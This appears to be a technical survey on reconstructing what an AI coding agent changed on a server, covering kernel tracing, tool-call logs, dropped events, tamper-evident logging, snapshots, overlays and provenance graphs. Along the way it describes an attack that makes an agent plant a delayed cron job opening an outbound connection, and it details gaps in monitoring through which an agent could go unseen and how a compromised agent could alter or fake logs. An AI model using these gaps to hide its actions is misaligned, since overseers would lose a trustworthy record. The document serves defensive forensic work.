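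AgentSight doesn't work equally well with every agent. In the 2026 version, Zheng and colleagues explain that programs such as Claude Code contain their own copy of the encryption library, so AgentSight has to find the right functions inside the program. It can't trace the code editor Cursor through eBPF and reads Cursor's session files instead. AgentSight's live view also falls back on session files and snapshots of running processes if it lacks administrator rights. An investigator should therefore check whether AgentSight's output came from the kernel or from the agent's own files before relying on it.

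### A job that runs hours later

Bao and colleagues describe a case that AgentSight's linking rules don't cover. An attacker gets an agent to write a script and add an entry to cron, the Linux service for scheduled jobs. An hour later, cron starts a shell that runs the script and opens a connection to the attacker's machine.

The shell descends from cron, so it isn't in the agent's process tree, and AgentSight's filter discards its events. Even if AgentSight recorded the whole system, the delay would far exceed the time window. Bao and colleagues infer this from AgentSight's design and leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work, but the inference seems sound.

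The nightly job in the example has the same problem. It runs the changed script on Wednesday, eleven hours after the agent stopped. That gap is about 79,000 times the longest window. Widening the window to eleven hours would link the agent to nearly everything that happened on the server.

Matching arguments across the whole system could find the connection, since the agent's replies mention `build.sh` and the job runs a file with that name. But if the agent also mentioned the script on Monday, the same rule would link the agent to the job's run on Tuesday at 2:00, which used the old version. The rule could also match a different file with the same name.

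AgentLoupe attaches a label to the file the agent wrote. Any later process that opens or runs the file picks up the label. Bao and colleagues used this method to trace the connection in their test back to the exchange with the model that had produced the script.

### Logs of tool calls

Logging an agent's tool calls is easier than tracing the kernel and can cover many machines. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the software company logged its developers' use of Cursor. Cursor can run an outside program at certain points, such as before a shell command or after a file edit. Elastic's script of about 280 lines logs the time, user, machine, command and file path, but not file contents, prompts or the model's replies. It collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines in the first two months after its rollout in May 2026.

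File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. With a short query, Elastic's security team can list every agent that read a file of keys or passwords, which helps determine what those agents could have reached. But the query checks the file path in the log, so it would miss a key read by a script that the agent started.

The script approves each action before it writes anything to the log, and Cursor goes ahead if the script crashes. A fault in the script therefore never holds up a developer, but it can leave an action unlogged. During the rollout, Elastic also found that Cursor silently failed to run the script if its path contained a space, and that Cursor loaded new hooks only when it restarted. The deployment tools reported success while no logs arrived. If an action is missing from such a log, that is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

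A log of tool calls doesn't show what the commands did, as CNCF acknowledges of Prempti, but it has some information that kernel logs lack. When an agent uses a remote tool, the tool-call log can include the tool's name, while the kernel log may show only an encrypted connection. Elastic found that its agents used more than 300 different servers that provide such tools, and that 86% of those servers had only one or two users. An investigator with both kinds of log can match them by time and command, using the tool-call log to see what the agent requested and the kernel log to see which files changed.

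### Gaps in coverage

A recorder that hooks only `openat` and `write` misses changes made in other ways, such as mapping a file into memory and changing it with ordinary memory operations. Creating the mapping takes a system call, but making the changes doesn't, so Tetragon hooks the security check for creating a mapping. Aqua Security's *security mmap file* lists what such a hook can record, including the path, the inode, whether the mapping permits writing, and whether it is shared or private. Only changes to a shared mapping reach the file. If the agent created a shared mapping that permits writing, the file belongs in the upper bound, though the record doesn't show whether the agent changed it.

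Audit's imprecise file rules have an advantage with shared, writable mappings. A program has to open a file for both reading and writing before it can create one, so a rule based on the requested access still records the file.

io_uring is a Linux interface that lets a program put requests in a queue shared with the kernel. The kernel can then carry out many operations without a separate system call for each, so hooks on the usual calls don't run. In *audit,io_uring,io-wq*, a discussion of an early patch to add Audit support, a participant worried that Audit would record the call that set up the work, but not how often the kernel repeated it or whether it succeeded. Briggs (2021), in *Add uringop support*, announced that the kernel had gained basic Audit support for io_uring, and proposed matching changes to Audit's tools. Administrators have to write separate rules for it, so a server with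 only ordinary system-call rules still has the gap.

Tetragon covers io_uring by hooking `security_file_permission`, a check that the kernel runs for reads and writes through several interfaces. Another hook covers system calls that truncate files.

Hooking the security checks also solves a problem with file paths. When a program calls `openat`, the path is in the program's own memory. A hook at the start of the call reads it there, and the kernel makes its own copy a moment later. Kourtis and Papagiannis (2024), in *File Monitoring with eBPF and Tetragon (Part 1)*, explain that the program can change the path in between, so the log can contain a harmless path when the kernel opened a different file. A hook at the security check runs after the kernel has made its copy, which the program can't change.

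However, the security check also comes before the write. A return value of 0 means the kernel allowed the write, but the write can still fail, for example because the disk is full. A recorder therefore needs one hook at the check to get the right file and another at the system call's return to get the result.

On Ubuntu, eBPF's dedicated hooks for the kernel's security checks require a rebuilt kernel, so Sekar and colleagues attach hooks only to the start and end of system calls. Tetragon attaches to the functions for these checks through a more general kind of hook, but the functions can change between kernel versions. For example, Linux 6.2 replaced the one for truncating files. A Tetragon policy that names only the old function will probably fail to load on a newer kernel, so it won't record reads or writes either.

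A recorder that selects files by path can miss access to a file that has several names. Kourtis and Papagiannis show this by reading a server's private key through a second name. Selecting files by inode catches access through any name. But if a program deletes a file and creates it again, as some editors do when saving, the new file has a different inode, and the kernel may reuse the old inode number for another file. The recorder has to update its list of inodes whenever a program replaces a file this way.

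Activity by background services is the hardest to trace to an agent, because a database server that carries out an agent's request isn't in the agent's process tree. An investigator can capture the server's writes by recording system calls across the whole machine, and the agent's connection to the server by hooking `connect`. But if other programs were using the database at the same time, these events don't show which writes the agent caused. The investigator needs the database's log of requests to determine that.

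### What the record shows in the example

Suppose a recorder with suitable hooks followed the agent's process tree for the full 30 hours and lost no events. The company also kept a log of the agent's tool calls.

| Object | Tool-call log | Kernel record of the process tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Source file, 2 Build script, 5 Notes file | Edits, if the agent used its editing tool | Writes |
| 3 Test log, 4 Shared package cache | Only the command that ran the build script | Writes by child processes |
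| 6 Deploy token | A read, if the agent used its reading tool | A read |
| 7 Remote production configuration | Perhaps the command that sent the change | A network connection |
| 8 Nightly report, 9 Local database, 10 Another user's files | Nothing | Nothing |

The kernel record gives a lower bound of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. For the notes file, it also gives the time of each write, so the investigator can check whether a backup ran while the altered text was in place. Such records usually leave out the text. Sekar and colleagues, for instance, log every argument except the data that a program reads or writes. The investigator therefore can't use the record to confirm that the agent restored the old text correctly.

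The system call record doesn't include the changes to the production configuration or the nightly report. The token read and the network connection suggest where to look for the configuration change. Nothing in the process tree points to the report, because the scheduled job wrote it after the agent had stopped.

The agent's processes never connected to the database socket. If the recorder covered every interface, and none of those processes had received an open connection from elsewhere, the agent didn't send the database any requests. The database still belongs in the upper bound because of the scheduled job.

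## Lost and altered records

In the example, an investigator can rule out requests from the agent to the database only if the kernel log is complete and unaltered. Missing records don't weaken the lower bound, because the recorded changes still happened.

### How a recorder loses events

A recorder's hooks run inside the kernel, but a separate program, the collector, usually writes the records to disk. Records stay in a fixed-size memory buffer until the collector reads them. If programs make system calls faster than the collector can handle the records, the buffer fills, and the recorder has to drop records or make the programs wait.

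A bigger buffer mostly delays the loss of records. If a buffer holds a million records, programs produce 1.2 million a second and the collector handles one million, the buffer fills in five seconds. In *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave three recorders the largest buffers that didn't crash the system. In a stress test on a 32-core machine, LTTng still lost 52% of events, Sysdig 88% and Linux Audit over 99%.

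Sekar and colleagues found that much of the cost comes from handing records over one at a time. On their 12-core machine, it took about 0.8 microseconds to queue a record and 2.9 to wake the collector. At 3.7 microseconds per call, a recorder can keep up with about 270,000 calls a second, but a busy machine can make millions. Their own recorder, eAudit, collects 100 records on each processor core before it queues them, and wakes the collector once every eight batches. The average cost per call falls to

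0.8/100 + 2.9/800 ≈ 0.01 microseconds.

eAudit's records average 17 bytes, compared with 850 for Linux Audit. It lost nothing in seven demanding tests on 12 cores, even at about 17 million calls a second. Sysdig lost over 95% of events in its worst test. Tetragon lost about 90% on a simulated mail server, although Sekar and colleagues doubt that its developers meant it to log every system call.

Later measurements were slightly less favourable. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, ran the same seven tests on virtual machines with 36 cores, and eAudit lost between 0 and 4.9% of events. It lost the most with a program that only reads and writes. It lost none while compiling the Linux kernel, the test most like the build in the example.

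Losing a single record can hide many of an agent's actions. If the record of a child process's creation is missing, the investigator can't connect that child to the agent. Everything the child and its descendants do is then left out of the agent's process tree, even if the log contains all of it.

A program that overloads a recorder can cause it to lose another program's records. Jiang and colleagues ran two web applications on one server, put one under heavy load, and then opened a connection through the other. Sysdig and Linux Audit missed the connection in all 120 attempts, and LTTng missed it in 107. A heavy software build could unintentionally hide an agent's other activity in the same way.

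Their alternative, NoDrop, gives each thread (a strand of execution within a process) its own buffer. When the buffer fills, the thread must process its own records before it continues. A busy program therefore slows itself down without displacing other programs' records. NoDrop lost no events in any test. It slowed applications by 6.6% on average, though a mail-server benchmark ran up to a third slower. It also needs its own kernel module and a processor feature that protects the recording code inside each program's memory.

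Linux Audit did far better in Sekar and colleagues' first tests, slowing programs severely but losing nothing. The difference may be that those tests used a single busy process, while Jiang and colleagues ran one on every core. A recorder's published loss rate is therefore a poor guide to what it lost on a particular server. It is better if the recorder numbers every event before buffering it. If the log then jumps from record 5,000 to record 5,200, the investigator knows that 199 records are missing and roughly when the gap occurred. Anything the agent could have changed during the gap has to go back into the upper bound.

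### Making changes to old records visible

An agent with administrator rights could change the recorder's files along with everything else on the server. Cryptography can't prevent this, but it can reveal changes to records made before the agent gained those rights. Mishra and Sekar's *Sealing the Window* credits Bellare and Yee with first formalising the idea.

It requires two functions. A hash function H turns any input into a short string, and recovering the input from the string is infeasible in practice. A message authentication code, or MAC, turns a secret key and a message into a short tag. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce the right tag for a different message. Let m(i) be the i-th record and K(i) its key.

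1. Before the run, the operator chooses a random key K(1), saves a copy on another machine and gives it to the recorder.
2. For each record, the recorder computes tag(i) = MAC(K(i), m(i)) and stores the tag with the record.
3. The recorder computes the next key, K(i+1) = H(K(i)), and erases K(i).
4. To check the log, an auditor starts from the saved copy of K(1), recomputes all the keys and tags, and compares the tags with those in the log.

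Here is a log with three records:

| Record | Event | Tag | Key left on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| m(1) | The agent's shell starts | MAC(K(1), m(1)) | K(2) = H(K(1)) |
| m(2) | A child process writes to the notes file | MAC(K(2), m(2)) | K(3) = H(K(2)) |
| m(3) | The agent gains administrator rights | MAC(K(3), m(3)) | K(4) = H(K(3)) |

The agent now controls the machine, but the only key on it is K(4). To change m(2) unnoticed, the agent would need K(2), which means reversing H twice. If it changes the record anyway, the auditor computes K(2) from K(1) and finds that the tag doesn't match. The auditor would also detect the deletion of m(2), because they would check m(3) as the second record, using K(2), but its tag was made with K(3).

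The chain doesn't protect the end of the log. If m(3) and its tag are both missing, the first two records still pass every check, and the auditor can't tell that there was a third. The recorder can fix this by regularly sending the number of records to another machine, which protects the log up to the last confirmed count. Nitro, a recorder by Zhao and colleagues, instead combines all the tags so far into one running tag and encrypts the copies it saves in the log. Someone hiding the removal of m(3) would need the running tag for the first two records, which they can't compute without the erased keys. The saved copies also help the auditor determine how much of an altered log is still intact.

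The chain also does not protect records made after the takeover. The agent has K(4), so it can produce valid tags for a fourth record and all later ones, whether or not those records are true.

A record is also unprotected until it has a tag. *Forward Secure Sealing*, a documentation page for Ghaf, an open-source platform for secure devices, describes a version that seals log entries at regular intervals, so the newest entries can be changed until the next seal. KennyLoggings, a recorder by Paccagnella and colleagues, avoids this gap by computing each tag in the kernel during the system call itself. Mishra and Sekar found that programs took 6 to 10 times as long with KennyLoggings and its successor QuickLog2, even on a single core. The original papers had reported slowdowns of around 10%, but with much lighter loads.

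If each record's tag simply uses the next key in a chain, one dropped record puts the auditor a key behind, and every later tag fails. QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of events in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Mishra and Sekar's recorder, WinSeal, numbers the records and chooses each key by number, so the records after a gap still pass. The auditor still can't tell from the gap whether the recorder was overloaded or someone deleted a record.

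### Getting records off the machine

A broken chain shows that someone changed the log, but recovering the old records requires a copy that the agent can't change. Slack's *syscall auditing at scale* describes go-audit, a recorder that the company's security team uses to send every record to another machine immediately. The receiving machine should be append-only, meaning that records can be added but not changed or deleted. An append-only setting on the agent's own server is not enough, because an administrator there can switch it off.

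Until a record arrives, whoever controls the server can still destroy it. Mishra and Sekar measured this delay for several recorders.

| Recorder | Delay before a record reaches storage | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Linux Audit, Sysdig | About 1 to 10 seconds under heavy load | A local file stays open to change afterwards |
| eAudit | About 75 milliseconds under heavy load, 7 seconds when idle | A local file stays open to change afterwards |
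| WinSeal, sending to an append-only server | Usually under 5 milliseconds | A working network connection |
| HardLog | None for critical calls, up to 15 milliseconds for others | A special device and a modified kernel |

*HardLog* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) stores the log on a dedicated device attached to the machine. A program that makes a critical call, such as starting another program, has to wait until the record of that call is on the device. The figures for HardLog are its design limits, not Mishra and Sekar's measurements.

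eAudit's result is surprising because Sekar and colleagues had designed it to keep the delay short. Each core checks only its own batch of records, and only when a program on that core makes a system call. If a core goes idle, its last few records can wait for many seconds. That could easily happen on an agent's server while the agent waits for the model's next reply. WinSeal, which builds on eAudit, lets active cores and a background program send off the waiting records. It slows programs by 9.5% on average, or 15% if it also computes tags.

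To judge whether a delay is short enough, Mishra and Sekar timed known attacks that gain administrator rights on Linux and then stop the recorder. The fastest took 8 milliseconds. WinSeal would usually have sent the first records of such an attack in time, but a faster attack is possible, and a network failure could extend the delay to minutes.

Another approach is to copy every record immediately into memory that the operating system can't change. *The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (2024) measured slowdowns of up to 52.6% for this method. Protected storage also doesn't help if an event was never recorded. Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, found that earlier protected recorders failed to record the vast majority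 of events in an attack because they logged too slowly.

### When a log stops supporting exclusions

Let T be the first moment the agent could have controlled the recorder, and let d be the longest time a record could have taken to reach storage outside the agent's control. If the log is otherwise complete, an investigator can use it to rule out events before T − d. From T − d on, the log gives only a lower bound on what the agent touched. The upper bound for that period has to come from the reachable set, calculated from all the access the agent could have had.

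T is the moment when the agent could have taken control, even if nothing indicates that it did. A log that the agent could have rewritten can't prove that the agent left it alone. If all the records stayed on the server without a chain of tags, the agent could also have rewritten those from before T, so the auditor can't use the log to rule out any part of the system. With a chain, the auditor can still rely on the records from before T that pass the check, provided something also confirms where the log ended.

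The harness often saves its transcript in a directory that the agent's account can write to, in which case the agent could have edited it at any time. A kernel log is safer when the agent's account has no administrator rights. As long as the agent had no way to get those rights, it could not have altered the log.

Suppose, however, that the agent could have read an administrator's password at 18:00 on Monday, and that the recorder was sending its records to a separate append-only server. The log still shows that the agent sent no requests to the database up to the last few milliseconds before 18:00. After 18:00, the agent could have changed anything on the server, including the deploy token and the other user's files, so the upper bound grows from eight objects to all ten.

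An agent that controls the recorder could add records of things that never happened, so the lower bound on what it touched also needs checking. For example, if the log records that the agent changed the build script on Tuesday morning, the investigator should compare the script with Sunday's backup to confirm the change.

### Collecting evidence from agents that may obstruct it

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for multi-agent systems based on the assumption that the record is "produced by the suspects". An agent might expect an investigation and write misleading explanations, and part of the logging system might omit or invent entries.

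HANSARD puts recorders, called witnesses, outside the agents' control at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and the delegation of tasks. Each witness numbers its entries, links them with hashes, and regularly publishes a short summary of them in an append-only public log. A missing entry leaves a gap in the numbers that shows up when the next entry arrives. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour goes into the record but doesn't count as evidence of what caused anything.

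Before the system starts, its operator also has to publish a signed list of the channels the witnesses cover and the known channels they don't. An investigator can then tell whether someone removed missing evidence or nobody ever collected it.

The design also limits what investigators may conclude. With a complete, sealed record from one witness, they can describe what that witness recorded. To claim that an event caused the harm, they also need to replay the run without that event and check whether the harm still occurs. To name a responsible person or organisation, they also need independent witnesses in separate organisations.

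Nobody has tested HANSARD as a whole. Sardianos and colleagues call it "an architecture, not a system" and report no implementation or experiments. They don't know whether its overhead would be acceptable on a busy system, and they say replay may not work with commercial models that change without notice. A witness also records only what passes through it, so an investigator would still need a kernel log to see which files an agent's commands changed.

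## File histories, snapshots and disk layers

A log of system calls can lose records, but most of the agent's changes to files stay on the disk. An investigator can find them by comparing the disk with an earlier copy or by reading any file histories the storage system kept.

### Histories attached to files

*Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) describes PASS, a modified Linux system that records where each version of a file came from. The paper's example is the command `sort a > b`, which sorts the lines of file `a` and writes them to file `b`.

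1. The shell creates a process, which opens `b` and loads the program `sort`. PASS attaches the command line, the environment settings, the kernel version and a reference to `sort` to the process.
2. The process reads `a`, and PASS adds a reference from the process to `a`.
3. The process writes to `b`, and PASS adds a reference from `b` to the process.
4. The process closes `b`, and PASS saves the history of `b` in a database.

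Anyone who later asks about `b` can follow the references back to `a`, and then to whatever produced `a`.

In the example, the nightly job read the old build script on Tuesday and the changed one on Wednesday. PASS would store these as separate versions, and only the changed one would have the agent's process in its history. An investigator could therefore tell that the agent's edit might have affected Wednesday's report but not Tuesday's.

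Versions also prevent cycles. Suppose program P reads `a` and then writes `b`, while program Q reads the old `b` and then writes `a`. With a single record per file, `b` would come from P, P from `a`, `a` from Q, and Q from `b`. Each file would be its own ancestor, which is impossible. With numbered versions, the cycle becomes two separate chains:

a₁ → P → b₂ and b₁ → Q → a₂.

Starting a new version at every write would prevent cycles like this one, but it would have added too much overhead in PASS, which usually waits until a program closes the file. If a new reference would complete a cycle, PASS merges the processes involved and gives the merged process all of their inputs. The history of `b` then includes everything Q read, which is more than it should include. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues say that handling cycles caused more errors than any other part of the system.

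Building the Linux kernel took 10.5% longer with PASS and used 11% more disk space. A biologist's protein comparison took 315 seconds instead of 309. PASS did worst with small files. Overwriting 2,500 of them took 4.4 seconds instead of 1.6. PASS's database also never shrinks, so about 3.5 MB of records remained after the test deleted those files.

PASS keeps the history of an old version but not its contents. It also treats everything a process has read as an input to everything the process writes afterwards. As a result, `mount`, which attaches disks, appeared in the history of simple sorted files because a standard library reads a list that `mount` updates. Muniswamy-Reddy, Braun and colleagues later argued in *Layering in Provenance Systems* that a history from one level, such as system calls, isn't enough, because people also think about their data at other levels. With an agent, for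 example, an investigator may want to know which tool call produced a file.

### Comparing two states of a disk

Few servers keep such histories, but many have backups or snapshots. A copy-on-write file system, such as ZFS or Btrfs, normally doesn't overwrite data in place. It writes the changed block to free space, then writes new copies of the blocks that point to it, up to a single root block. A snapshot keeps the old root and shares every unchanged block with the current file system, so a new snapshot takes up almost no space. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to take a Btrfs snapshot at 10 to 100 milliseconds. A program can compare two snapshots quickly by starting at both roots and skipping the blocks they share.

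Restoring a snapshot can destroy evidence. Zhong and colleagues point out that a ZFS rollback discards all changes made since the snapshot, including those that would show what went wrong. Someone should copy the current state elsewhere first.

A hash tree makes it quick to compare copies on different disks. Each file has a hash of its contents, and each directory has a hash computed from the names and hashes of its entries. If two directories have the same hash, everything below them is almost certainly identical. Suppose a disk has 100 directories, each with 100 subdirectories of 100 files. To find one changed file among the million, a program compares the root hash and then 100 hashes at each of three levels, or 301 in total.

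However, the program needs up-to-date hashes, and unless the file system maintains them, it has to read every file to compute them. Many tools save time by skipping files whose size and modification time haven't changed. Programs can set a file's modification time, so these tools can miss a change that leaves the size the same. The earlier copy also has to be genuine. If the company stored Sunday's root hash on a machine the agent couldn't reach, an investigator can use it to check that nobody has altered the backup since.

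The version control system Git uses a hash tree, but it covers only the files that users have added to a project. It misses files outside the project and files that users tell it to ignore, which often include passwords and other sensitive data. It also keeps its history in an ordinary directory that the agent may be able to delete. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks for which Zhong and colleagues could judge recovery, 31% were easy to reverse, for example with Git. Another 29% took substantial effort, such as restoring backups, and 40% involved permanent loss.

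Suppose the company compares its whole disk on Wednesday morning with Sunday's backup. The differences are {1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 9, 10}. This set is neither a lower nor an upper bound on what the agent changed. It includes the database and the other user's files, which the agent didn't change, and leaves out the notes file and the remote production configuration, which it did. The company can rule out the other user's files because they are outside the reachable set, but it can't rule out the database this way.

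Even the nightly report's entry is correct partly by luck. A comparison on Tuesday afternoon would already have included the report, because the job had rewritten it that morning using the old script.

More frequent snapshots could catch the change to the notes file, but only if one was taken while the altered text was in place. If snapshots were hourly and the agent restored the text after 10 minutes, the chance of catching the change would be about one in six.

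### Overlay layers

Giving the agent its own place to write separates its changes from everyone else's. OverlayFS does this by merging a lower directory, which it never changes, with an upper directory, which receives all the writes. Brown, in *Overlay Filesystem*, explains what happens when a program edits a file that exists only in the lower directory:

1. The program opens the file for writing.
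2. OverlayFS creates any missing parent directories in the upper directory, then a new file with the same owner, permissions and modification time.
3. It copies the data into the new file. Brown calls this process copy-up.
4. The program writes to the copy.

When a program deletes a file from the lower directory, OverlayFS hides the file from the merged view by putting a marker called a whiteout under the same name in the upper directory. It can also hide everything in a lower directory by marking a new upper directory of the same name as opaque.

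To rename a file in a lower layer, OverlayFS copies the file up, moves the copy to its new name and leaves a whiteout under the old one. By default, OverlayFS returns an error when a program tries to rename a lower directory, and the `mv` command then copies the entire directory. With the `redirect_dir` option, OverlayFS moves the directory without copying its contents and stores the original path as an attribute.

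An investigator can then read the upper directory as a list of changes:

| What the agent did | What the upper directory contains |
|---|---|
| Edited a file | A full copy with the new contents |
| Deleted a file | A whiteout |
| Renamed a file | A copy under the new name and a whiteout under the old one |
| Opened a file for writing but changed nothing | An identical copy |
| Changed a file and restored it | A copy with the original contents, usually with a later modification time |
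| Created a file and deleted it again | Nothing |
| Read a file | Nothing |

The list of net changes is complete for that mount (the merged view at one place in the file system). As long as the lower directory stays the same, a path can look different only if the upper directory has an entry for it or one of its parent directories has a whiteout, an opaque mark or a redirect.

Brown warns that OverlayFS's behaviour is undefined if anyone changes the lower directory while the overlay is mounted. On a server with other users, the lower directory should therefore be a read-only snapshot, not the live disk.

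Suppose the agent in the example had worked in a private overlay on top of a snapshot from 9:00 on Monday, and the company had copied its changes to the live disk when it stopped. The upper directory would contain {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. It would not include the other user's files, because that user edited them outside the overlay. It would include the notes file, even though the file's text was back to normal.

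The production configuration, the report and the database aren't on the list because the nightly job runs outside the overlay. The database would be missing even if the agent had sent it requests, since the database server also writes outside the overlay. Reading the deploy token leaves no trace, not even a new last-access time, because OverlayFS doesn't update that time when a program reads a lower file.

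The overlay also lets the company review the build script before the nightly job can use it. If the company rejects the change, the job runs the old script and the agent never affects the report.

### Paths and inodes

To compare two states, a program has to match files in one with files in the other. It can match them by path or by inode, and the two methods can give different results.

| Event | Matching by path | Matching by inode |
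|---|---|---|
| The agent renames a file | One file is gone and another is new | The same file has a new name |
| An editor saves a file by replacing it | The same file has new contents | One file is gone and another is new |
| The agent edits a file that has two names | Two files changed | One file changed |

Matching files by path shows what a program will find when it opens a given name, which is usually what matters for repairs. Matching by inode is better for following a file as it moves, and systems that label files to trace an agent's influence often attach the labels to inodes. PASS looks up a file's history by inode number, so the history survives a rename. But inode numbers can't be used to match files on a disk with their copies in a backup on another disk, because the copies have new inodes.

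Overlays complicate both methods. Copy-up creates a new file, and if the upper and lower directories are on different disks, the inode number that programs see may change. By default, copy-up also breaks the connection between two names for the same file. If the agent edits the file under one name, the other name still leads to the old contents. The upper directory therefore lists one changed file, whereas on an ordinary disk the change would appear under both names.

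This can cause trouble when someone copies the change back to the live disk. If their tool writes into the existing file, the contents change under both names, including the one that wasn't on the list. If it replaces the file, only one name gets the new contents. Checking how many names each file has before merging can help avoid this.

### Workspaces built for agents

Several recent systems use copy-on-write storage to let agents try something and discard it if it fails. BranchFS, which Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, present, gives each attempt its own branch of a directory. A branch stores only the files that have changed and markers for those the agent deleted. BranchFS looks for a file in the branch first, then in any parent branches, then in the original directory. To merge a successful branch, it works as follows:

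1. It collects the branch's changed files and deletion markers.
2. It applies the deletions to the parent.
3. It copies the changed files into the parent.
4. It invalidates all the other branches of that parent, because they started from a state that is now out of date.

BranchFS can't combine changes from several branches, so it keeps only the changes from the first one to merge. Nobody can write to the parent while branches exist. This prevents conflicts but would be awkward for the example's package cache, which other accounts may need to update during the agent's 30 hours. Discarding a branch deletes its stored changes, so an investigator who might need them should copy them first.

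Creating a branch in BranchFS took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the directory had 100 files or 10,000. Merging took 0.3 milliseconds for 1 KB of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for 1 MB. File reads ran at 19% of normal speed, or 82% with an option that lets reads of unmodified files bypass BranchFS.

Zhong and colleagues found that BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second kernel build, and a bug then stopped their test. BranchFS runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel, so many requests need an extra round trip. Wang and Zheng's test read a single file in 64 KB pieces, while a build makes many small requests, so the kernel build is probably the better guide to how much BranchFS would slow a coding agent.

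Zhong and colleagues' own system, YoloFS, runs inside the kernel. Its read and write speeds were within 2% of an ordinary file system's. It covers the agent's entire view of the file system, not just a project directory, and holds all changes until the user accepts or rejects them. By default, it takes a snapshot after each command and lists the files that changed.

YoloFS keeps changes that the agent later reverses. If the agent in the example altered the notes file with one command and restored it with another, the altered text would still be available. If a single command did both, only the final text would remain.

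The list of changes can also help the agent. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, even though in one of them a deployment script had deleted the project's source directory. The user could still reject those changes.

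Turso's *AgentFS with copy-on-write overlay filesystem* describes a system that stores an agent's changes in a database file. On Linux, the project directory is an overlay and most other directories are read-only, but the agent can write directly to `/tmp` and to a few directories in the user's home, such as `~/.npm`, `~/.local` and `~/.claude`. Changes there don't appear in the overlay, so if the example's package cache were in `~/.npm`, the list of changes would omit object 4. A program the agent put in `~/.local` could also run later, outside the sandbox.

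AgentFS records a rename as a deletion and a new file, according to Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays*. Users copy the changes they want into the project themselves, or delete the database file to discard everything. Turso estimates that 1 MB of changes to a 10 GB project takes about 1 MB of storage. This holds only if the changed files are small, because AgentFS copies a whole file the first time the agent writes to it. Changing one byte in a 1 GB file would take 1 GB. Turso says that AgentFS also records every file operation and tool call in the database, which can help explain the changes.

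Dong and colleagues' DeltaBox extends OverlayFS to freeze the upper directory after each of the agent's steps and put a new one on top. Each frozen layer then lists the net changes since the previous one. Ordinary OverlayFS has to remount the directory to add a layer, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't create more than about 50 snapshots with it.

DeltaBox also saves the memory of the agent's processes. If a rollback restores only the files, a running process may still have the discarded contents in memory and write them back. But DeltaBox covers only the files in the task's project directory, and it can't reverse changes on remote services. In the example, discarding all the agent's work on the server would not undo its changes to the production configuration.

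## Following effects from process to file to process

The record of the agent's process tree and the private overlay both gave {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, which omits the nightly report. To find the report, an investigator has to follow the agent's influence from the build script to the job, and then to whatever the job wrote.

A provenance graph makes it possible to trace an agent's effects from process to file to process. It has a node for each process, file and network connection, and an edge for each event that may have carried influence from one to another. The software that records these events has to cover the whole machine, since nobody knows in advance which programs will read the agent's files.

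### The order of events

Every edge has a source, a target and a time. When a process writes to a file, the edge runs from the process to the file. When a process reads a file, the edge runs from the file to the process, even though the process made the system call. When a process starts another, the edge runs from parent to child.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs*, define when one event may depend on another. For events e₁ = (u₁, v₁, t₁) and e₂ = (u₂, v₂, t₂), with sources u, targets v and times t, e₂ may depend on e₁ if

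v₁ = u₂ and t₁ < t₂.

One event can affect another only if it happens first and its target is the second event's source. Suppose the agent edited the build script at 10:00 on Tuesday, and the job read the script at 2:00 on Tuesday and again at 2:00 on Wednesday. Only Wednesday's read came after the edit, so only Wednesday's job could depend on it.

The rule finds possible influence. Li and colleagues point out that two events can satisfy it even if no data passed between them. For example, a process might read a file, ignore it, and then write something unrelated.

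Some events last a while, so the rule needs a start time and an end time for each. *PROGQL* (Shao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) links two events if the first started before the second ended. If a shell reads a long script piece by piece from 2:00 to 2:10 and someone edits the script at 2:05, the edit may affect the later pieces. A rule that compared only start times would miss this. *Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen) treats the mapping of a file into memory as one event that lasts until the process exits.

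### Searching backward and forward

King and Chen's BackTracker (2003) starts with something suspicious and searches for its causes. It reads the log backward and gives each object in its dependency graph a time threshold. Only events before the threshold could have affected the object early enough to be among those causes.

Suppose someone notices at 9:00 on Wednesday that the nightly report is wrong. The search goes as follows:

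1. The report enters the graph with a threshold of 9:00 on Wednesday.
2. The job wrote to the database at 2:01. The database isn't in the graph, so the search skips this event.
3. The job also wrote to the report at 2:01. The job enters the graph with a threshold of 2:01.
4. The job read the build script at 2:00. The script enters with a threshold of 2:00 on Wednesday.
5. The agent's shell wrote to the script at 10:00 on Tuesday. The shell enters, and the search continues with whatever the shell had read or received before then.

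The search also adds Tuesday's job, which wrote the previous report, unless the recorder distinguishes between versions of the report. When an event lasting from x to y affects an object with threshold t, BackTracker adds the event's source if x < t and gives that source the threshold min(t, y).

Finding out what an agent affected requires a forward search. The search starts by marking the harness, then reads the log from the beginning and marks the target of each event whose source is already marked.

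| Time | Event | Newly marked |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 9:00 | Harness starts the agent's shell | Shell |
| Mon 15:00 | Another user's editor writes to their files | Nothing |
| Mon 16:00 | Shell writes to the notes file | Notes file (5) |
| Tue 2:00 | Tuesday's job reads the build script, writes to the report and the database | Nothing |
| Tue 10:00 | Shell writes to the source file and the build script | Source file (1), build script (2) |
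| Tue 10:05 | Shell starts a build, which writes to the test log and the package cache | Build process, test log (3), package cache (4) |
| Tue 11:00 | Shell reads the deploy token and sends data to the production service | Network connection |
| Wed 2:00 | Wednesday's job reads the build script | Job |
| Wed 2:01 | Wednesday's job writes to the report and the database | Report (8), database (9) |

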